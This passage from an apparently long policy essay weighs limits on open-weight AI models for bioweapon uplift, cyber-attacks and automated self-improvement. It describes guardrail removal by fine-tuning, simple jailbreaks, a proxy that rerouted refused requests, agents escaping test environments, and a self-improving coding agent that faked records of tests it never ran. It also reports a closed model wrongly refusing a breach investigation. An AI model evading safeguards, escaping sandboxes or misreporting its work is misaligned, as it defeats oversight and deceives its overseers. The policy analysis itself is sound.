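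Work done on a computer may also come to cover more of the process. Researchers can now pay to use some automated laboratories remotely, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2024 that this could reduce the need for hands-on skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, raises a related problem in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A general AI agent can operate specialised biological design software, and the combination may have abilities that evaluators would miss if they tested the agent and the software separately.

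### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest public experiment on whether models help novices with physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could work in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had only the internet.

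Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that is common in laboratories. They had to measure liquids accurately, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

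The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models raising it 2.6 times, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

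The other results lean in favor of the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without models, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

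Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to do something. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't recognize the errors. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more confident that models would have helped.

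Whether a 1.4-fold improvement is small depends on the rest of the attack. In the invented example from the previous section, attackers make two attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 800 expected deaths a year, and multiplying it by 2.6 would add 3,200. So the trial supports neither the claim that models had no effect nor the claim that they had made bioweapons accessible to everyone.

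The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But a real attacker could study at night and take longer than eight weeks, or recruit someone with experience.

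The age of the models is the biggest limitation. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse to answer, describes studies of this kind as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A regulator who waits for a large laboratory trial will therefore be deciding about a model that developers have already replaced.

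### What open models add

Hong and colleagues tested closed models. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied what a skilled attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had machine learning experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch, and then did what that attacker would do.

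OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with harmful requests until it rarely refused, which did not damage its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology questions, on experimental procedures containing deliberate mistakes, and on using a web browser for research. They call this process malicious fine-tuning and did not publish the resulting weights.

The altered model did much better than the released one on several tests, mainly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point, and scored below it on the rest. In tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1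 with a browser.

OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal safety group concluded that even an altered version of gpt-oss didn't reach that level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, given how well rival open models performed.

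OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this answer, but it published enough detail for others to criticise the study. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. The rival open models would probably have improved too, so the scores exaggerate how much gpt-oss added, and that flaw counts in favour of the study's conclusion. Other flaws could have led the study to understate the danger, since the biology datasets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried training the model on a large new body of biological text.

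The study's method is more useful than its conclusion about open models. The published gpt-oss scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The altered version answered them and scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Testing only the published version would have missed that ability. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level.

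An evaluation of a newer open model is much weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Participants didn't know which model they had, and they did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material help. The experiment can't support that conclusion because the sample was small, one participant's score was far from the others, and there was no comparison group using the internet without a model. At best, it is evidence about whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and Reflection accepts that the result isn't statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

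### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the likely users are teams that include experts.

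The difference matters for open release because the six questions have different answers at each threshold. Scientists have published a great deal about known pathogens, so a model mostly helps a novice find and understand that research. A vaccine may already exist, and companies that sell DNA know which sequences to look for. Most of this does not hold for a novel pathogen, but far fewer people could carry out the work, even with a model's help.

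Anthropic first reported that it couldn't rule out significant help to novices in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that other developers would soon produce similar models and that one of them might publish the weights. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, conceded that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, since few people want to commit such an attack and materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, but he didn't find this reassuring enough to rely on.

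By February 2026 this doubt extended to more capable attackers. Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold at all. Its system card (safety test report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though graders found no plan fully workable.

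In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it hadn't crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work without enabling the team to invent something worse than nature has produced. A rule with only these two thresholds could therefore miss the danger of experts working faster on weapons that already exist.

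Companies take precautions when they can't rule out that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, even if they haven't shown that it can. This is fairly easy with a closed model, because the developer can add filters and still sell access. A developer of open weights has no such middle option. If it withholds every model it can't prove safe, it may soon have to withhold all of its best models, because tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it's safe. But if it withholds only models that are proven dangerous, it may release a dangerous one that it can't take back.

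### Scientists who used Claude

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of working scientists using Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The company couldn't establish that any of the scientists intended harm, or that anyone would use the research for a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

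One case involved a grant application to study ways of making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the request in May. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that filters stopped this researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The remaining cases concerned toxins and orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox.

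Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and counted about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Many could be ordinary science. Knowing which mutations help bird flu spread lets health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it also shows someone trying to create one which mutations to aim for.

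The cases suggest that trials with novices may miss the people who matter most, because the users in these cases already had training, colleagues and laboratories. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, observed that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon and instead ask for specialised help one step at a time (Leong, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but its current models are no longer well below that level.

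Supporters of restriction can point out that Anthropic saw all this only because Claude is a closed model. That is a strong argument for keeping the most capable biological models closed, although it comes from a company that sells closed models.

The chikungunya case also shows how access controls on a closed model can fail. The user reached Claude through an intermediary that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically sent any rejected request to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the network, but the operator came back with new identities. Monitoring one company's model is of limited use when a slightly weaker model with fewer safeguards is always available.

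### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned the dangerous material would spare developers some of this dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites encouraging evidence for filtering such material out of training data, but OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss shows that mild filtering can fail. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still scored about the same on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut.

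Halving the data is a weak test, because a model may still learn most of a subject from the remaining half, as a student would from half the textbooks. The two models also differed in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can't assume a capability is gone just because it has filtered the data.

Filtering has clearer effects on specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke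 and colleagues, 2026) describes both results.

Some of them also took part in a study that reversed part of the effect. The researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, which made it better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity. The original Evo's developers had also excluded these viruses. In 2024, less than a month after its release, someone fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans.

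Filtering therefore gives a published model less protection when the missing data is easy to find. A user can also give a filtered language model the missing information by supplying documents or letting it search the web. Filtering probably does most to stop novices, who don't know what is missing. It does less to stop the scientists in Anthropic's cases, and it makes the model less useful to their colleagues who work on vaccines.

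### How narrow a limit can be

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2024 recommendations cover only two dangers. One is a model that makes it substantially faster or easier to bring back extinct viruses with pandemic potential, or viruses that now exist only in laboratories. The other is a model that does the same for creating new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. This split roughly matches the one between known and novel weapons, but the recommendations are narrower than Anthropic's thresholds because they leave out chemical weapons and anything that can't cause a pandemic, including Anthropic's toxin cases.

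The Center didn't want export controls on open models in 2024, but it asked the US government to prepare narrow ones in case models became dangerous enough to warrant them. It also asked the government to consider whether people could get an equivalent model from a country outside US control. It wanted the policy ready in advance because it thought current capabilities were a poor guide to future ones.

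Even this wording could have broad effects. A general model with the narrow capability it identifies can also write code and translate letters, and a ban on publishing the model's weights would withhold those uses too. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "substantially" easier, which the laboratory trial shows is hard to measure.

Bloomfield and colleagues, several of whom work at the same Center, propose to restrict data instead. They sort biological data into five levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The vast majority falls into BDL-0, which anyone may use freely. The controls become stricter as data becomes more likely to teach a model how viruses spread, evade immunity or cause severe disease. BDL-4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than their natural forms and come from families that could cause human pandemics.

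The proposal applies only to a narrow subset of newly created data, so it wouldn't remove anything already on the internet. Approved scientists could still work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system. They would run their programs there, but couldn't take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Officials would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

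This approach appeals to supporters of open models because developers could publish nearly everything, while an attacker who downloaded a model would lack the data needed to make it dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument themselves.

The plan assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model needs experimental data about what viruses do, in addition to their genetic sequences, to acquire the worst capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will survive and spread from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision. Controls on new data would also do little about a language model that helps a novice follow published methods. These controls address novel weapons, so protecting against known ones requires either limiting the model or adding an obstacle elsewhere.

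### Screening DNA orders

Scientists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping. This screening acts on the materials stage, so it works the same whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It also puts no burden on ordinary AI users. Greenblatt guessed that serious screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs.

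Opponents of limits on open weights have their strongest argument on bioweapon guidance. The knowledge is already partly public, the one large laboratory trial found no clear effect on its main outcome, and making a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools someone uses. Opponents can also argue that if the physical steps stop attackers, governments should first make those steps harder.

Screening has gaps, though. It depends on every supplier taking part, and it works best against known pathogens, because a company can't compare an order with a weapon that nobody has seen. Better models might also help someone get past it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the typical expert on a test that included evading DNA screening. A government therefore can't treat screening as a complete replacement for limits on models.

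The law also doesn't yet require every DNA supplier to screen orders. In 2024, the White House issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy DNA only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers with no federal money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In 2026, campaigners were still asking for compulsory screening and record-keeping in an open letter cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). For now, an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a decision to publish a dangerous model has to take that into account.

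## Cyber-attack assistance

Restricting help with cyberattacks is harder to justify than restricting help with making a pandemic virus, even though open models are already more useful for serious hacking than the evidence shows them to be for making such a virus. The worst realistic harm is smaller, and far more people have a lawful need for the capability, because every company that writes software and every organisation that runs a network has to defend itself. An attacker and an engineer who wants to repair a program also both start by finding a flaw in it.

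A model that writes good code tends to be good at hacking too. To write or fix a program, it has to work out what the code will do with unexpected input, and an attacker needs the same understanding. The Chinese developer Z.ai titled its August 2026 announcement of an open model "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes. The word "emergent" suggests that the model's hacking skill developed alongside its coding skill.

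### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose a hospital's appointment program has room for a name of 50 characters but never checks the length. A longer name may spill into memory that holds something else and crash the program. Computer security textbooks explain this kind of flaw. Finding it means noticing one missing check among perhaps a million lines of code. Writing an exploit means constructing an input that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing, which is usually much harder because modern systems have several protections against it. To run a whole attack, someone has to use the exploit to get into one machine, move to others and reach something valuable, such as patient records, before anyone stops them.

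Every programmer needs explanations of security flaws, and every software company should be looking for flaws in its own code. Fewer people need working exploits, which security researchers write to prove that a flaw is serious, because overworked maintainers receive many reports of bugs that turn out to be harmless. Only a small group needs a system that can run an entire attack, mainly the testers companies hire to break into their own networks.

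A restriction would hinder lawful users least if it covered only whole attacks and perhaps reliable exploit writing. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly proposes applying rules to specific abilities a model has shown in testing, such as consistently writing exploits for critical flaws, rather than to entire models. He also suggests publishing a model's core weights while licensing the parts most useful for attacks, though he admits that this is technically challenging.

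The main obstacle to a narrow restriction is that a model doesn't store the ability to write exploits separately from the ability to explain flaws or help with ordinary coding. The developer of a closed model can let it explain a flaw to one customer and have it refuse to write an exploit for another, but a developer who withholds an open model because it writes exploits also withholds its ordinary coding help.

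### How far open models get

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold in the network and then works alone. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and averaged the number of steps completed. It published the results in 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

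Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for hacking even when it came out. AISI couldn't tell whether a model stalls because it can't solve a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

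GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, where it roughly matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. The hardest of these tasks would typically need someone with more than ten years of experience. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same weakness with long attacks. In one set of multi-stage scenarios, GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never completed an attack.

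AISI's range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes 11 steps there might not get past the second in a real bank. But AISI didn't tune the open models for their best performance, and a human attacker could take over at the step where a model gets stuck. Failed attempts are also cheap, since a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

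Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic tested on exploit writing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete exploits on its own. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test that uses flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4% of another 100 tasks, all of which GLM-5.2 had failed.

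Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger of a free one. The comparison with Mythos Preview is still striking, because Anthropic had considered that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Even a 4% success rate is a concern, because one working exploit can be used against everyone who runs the same program and hasn't updated it.

Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. We can't tell from this how much the model helped, since criminals were attacking organisations all over the world long before they had AI.

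### A model that refused nothing

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tested both whether GLM-5.2 could do harmful work and whether it would agree to. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI put the model's abilities in both fields a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

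The biological result is probably the more worrying of the two, because refusing such requests would inconvenience few lawful users. However, the result doesn't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, so they do little to stop a skilled attacker. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering the weights, and Kumari reports that the model could still do most of its normal work. Without altering the weights, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. In Commey's mathematical model, even removable safeguards were worth having because they discourage opportunists, but GLM-5.2 lacked them.

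### Whether access helps defenders

Because GLM-5.2 answers such requests, Hugging Face's investigators could use it after the July break-in, when a closed model had refused to help them, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported. They were trying to reverse engineer the attackers' code to see what it did. The guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this as an attempt to build an exploit, according to CBS News. Such errors can happen because an investigator and a criminal may paste in the same malicious code and ask the same question about it.

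A few days later, Hugging Face joined Microsoft, CrowdStrike and others in signing NVIDIA's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also expect many teams with access to find and repair more flaws than a few teams could. NVIDIA gains from the spread of open models because it sells the chips that run them, but CrowdStrike's business is cyber-defence.

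The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a model that will answer them. It's weaker evidence that the model has to match the attacker's, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and still worked. Closed-model companies could have solved the immediate problem by approving investigators in advance, but that wouldn't help organisations whose code, logs or vulnerability reports can't easily leave their own systems. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* identifies a use for local models in such organisations.

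Amodei answered the letter in the July statement Anthropic published. He rejected the claim that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite "at least as likely", though he didn't deny that open models help some defenders. He thought tests before release should settle the question.

His example was biology, where defence takes years, and it doesn't transfer well to software, where a company can sometimes release a patch within a day. Fasano and colleagues, who work for him, accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. His tests can measure how well a model writes exploits, but the answer also depends heavily on how quickly the owners of vulnerable computers will install patches, which the tests can't measure.

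### Slow repairs

Software defenders have some advantages. The maker of a program has its source code, can search it for flaws before selling the program, and can protect every customer with one repair. Mythos Preview's limited release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Patching was slower, and by late May open-source projects had fixed only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them.

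Schools, hospitals and utilities are often slow to install fixes for software flaws. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner to update it. A water company may depend on control equipment that its manufacturer stopped supporting years ago, and many schools have no security staff. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

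Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program's old and new versions. AI makes it cheaper to act on such clues. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) had already predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws, with critical infrastructure among the likely victims.

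Each repair protects the people who install it, but it also gives attackers a clue about the flaw that they can use against people who don't. Finding more flaws can therefore hurt organisations that are slow to update, even when defenders find them first. Broad access to these capabilities probably helps a cloud company that updates its machines every day, but probably harms a small hospital that updates them twice a year. Both sides of the dispute may be right about the defenders they have in mind.

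Moonshot, which develops the open Kimi models, argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That could help some of the slowest defenders. But a hospital that bought its software often doesn't have the source code, and if it finds a flaw it must wait for the supplier to fix it.

A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening security. He expects everyone to eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. Even if that happens, delaying it could spare some hospitals an attack, provided someone pays for their security updates in the meantime.

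### The comparison with fuzzers

Public bug-finding tools have existed for decades. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Anyone can download one, and attackers use them too. Google runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects, and by its own count this had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Supporters of open models can reasonably ask why an AI model that finds bugs should be treated differently.

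The comparison with fuzzers holds up well for finding flaws, since both models and fuzzers produce far more crashes than serious security problems. AI agents produced 759 crashes in work with CyberGym, a test of AI hacking skills, and noze reports that manual checking confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws among them. Researchers can also find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such a model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Restricting models' ability to find flaws would therefore take a useful tool from defenders, while attackers could still search in other ways.

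But a fuzzer only finds the crash. A skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is dangerous, write the exploit, get into a network and decide what to do there. The shortage of people who can do all this has probably protected many organisations that neglect their updates. GLM-5.3 can do some of the exploit writing by itself, and the models in AISI's range completed many of the later steps without help.

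Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a tool that speeds up one task helps them little, but an agent that assists with all their tasks could help them much more. He describes criminals supervising teams of agents that break into networks, keep their access and spread to other machines.

Supporters of openness could answer that people already share tools for later stages of an attack. Metasploit, a free framework with a large collection of ready-made exploits, has been public since 2003, and professional testers use it routinely. It is a better comparison here than fuzzers, but its users still have to choose an exploit that fits the target and know what to do once it works, whereas an agent can make those choices and try to write a new exploit when none fits.

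Autonomous agents also differ from fuzzers and other earlier bug-finding tools because an honest user can cause an attack by accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot's open Kimi K3 escaped from one of AISI's test environments, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

### Vetted access

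Closed-model companies can offer help with ordinary security work to everyone and limit help with writing exploits to people they have vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Approved users can then get fewer refusals than the public. In June 2026 OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive.

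Z.ai used a temporary version of this arrangement for an open model, GLM-5.3. It announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that at first only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It then published the weights under a licence with very few conditions, and anyone who downloaded them could bypass the vetting.

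Two weeks may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but it helps very little at a hospital that has to schedule every update around its patients. Z.ai's delay was still worthwhile, because lawful users lost almost nothing by waiting.

Vetting also works badly if people apply only after an attack has begun. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, ran into refusals during an emergency. Volunteer maintainers and small hospitals are even less likely to have arranged special access beforehand. Criminals can also eventually get a tool despite vetting. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security, screens its customers, but ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years.

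### Models with less hacking ability

In late 2026 several Chinese developers tried to make the models themselves worse at cyber-attacks. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

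On that date Tencent released its open model Hy4. The Straits Times reports in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network), and limited the cyber data to "defensive" content. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba's recent models also have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba went further with its newest flagship Qwen model by keeping the weights private.

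These companies may have been responding to their government as well as to the danger. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The proposal could also restrict the overseas release of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. The press reports on the three companies' models include no measurements of how much coding or hacking ability the models lost. A convincing test would compare two versions of one model, one trained with the cyber material and one without, on ordinary programming, repairing flaws and writing exploits. Testers would then try to train the missing ability back in, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

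The reduction may not survive such an attempt. Much of the skill needed for hacking is general programming skill, which these companies want to keep, and a user can supply the missing knowledge from public manuals. Removing the practice environments might have a more lasting effect than removing the text. A model can quickly learn about a flaw from text, but it may need a lot of practice to complete a 32-step attack, and few criminals have the equipment to provide that practice. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers the removal of attack material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

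Restricting these capabilities may also hinder defenders. Tencent filtered out reverse engineering, which Hugging Face's investigators needed in July. If every open model lacked that skill, the next company in that position might have no capable model to use if closed models refused to help.

Attackers who have downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it, so making a new model worse at hacking prevents harm only if the full version would have been better at it than GLM-5.3. In line with this, Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But if that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights that match the best of them and still meet that aim.

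## Automated self-improvement

A model that can improve AI models might give people abilities that nobody found in testing. Automated AI research is therefore a third candidate for restriction, after bioweapon guidance and help with cyberattacks. It is the hardest of the three to write a rule for, because the work itself harms no one and companies and universities do it every day.

### How a self-improvement loop works

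Suppose a researcher wants a small language model to learn faster. She gives an AI agent the training program, a computer and a test. The agent proposes a change, such as altering how far each training step moves the model's weights. It runs the program with that change, scores the resulting model on the test, and keeps the change if the score has improved. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. Human researchers work similarly, but an agent can try hundreds of ideas overnight.

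The self-improvement loop needs a score that takes little compute to calculate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making a model run efficiently than with inventing new model designs, which take a lot of compute to check.

Some self-improvement loops leave the model's weights unchanged and instead change its instructions, its tools or the program that passes work to it. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI published with its code in 2025. It keeps a collection of coding agents built around the same fixed language model. In each round it picks an agent, has it rewrite part of its own program, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The researchers reported that after 80 rounds the best agent solved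 50% of the tasks in a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. Better tools for editing files accounted for some of the gain. The researchers also found that one agent had faked a record of tests it had never run.

Other loops change the training itself and produce a new model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment lasts five minutes. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, those changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

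Recursive self-improvement usually means that an AI system trains a successor, which then does the next round of research. Neither system does this. The Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on its fixed model, and autoresearch trained a model far too small to replace the agent.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research operation, including training, evaluating and deploying successors. The loop's strength depends on how much a better model raises research productivity, how much harder each further improvement is to find, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. The loop can speed up while people still do much of the work, provided they check and combine the AI's contributions efficiently. A rule that applied only after people had stopped taking part would therefore miss loops that were already speeding up.

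### Harm without a victim

Improving a language model is lawful and has no victim, unlike spreading a virus or breaking into a hospital's network. Any harm comes later, either because people use the better model for weapons or hacking, or because they lose control of it, as in the AI takeover that Greenblatt fears. Toner's argument against nonproliferation concerns misuse and doesn't cover loss of control.

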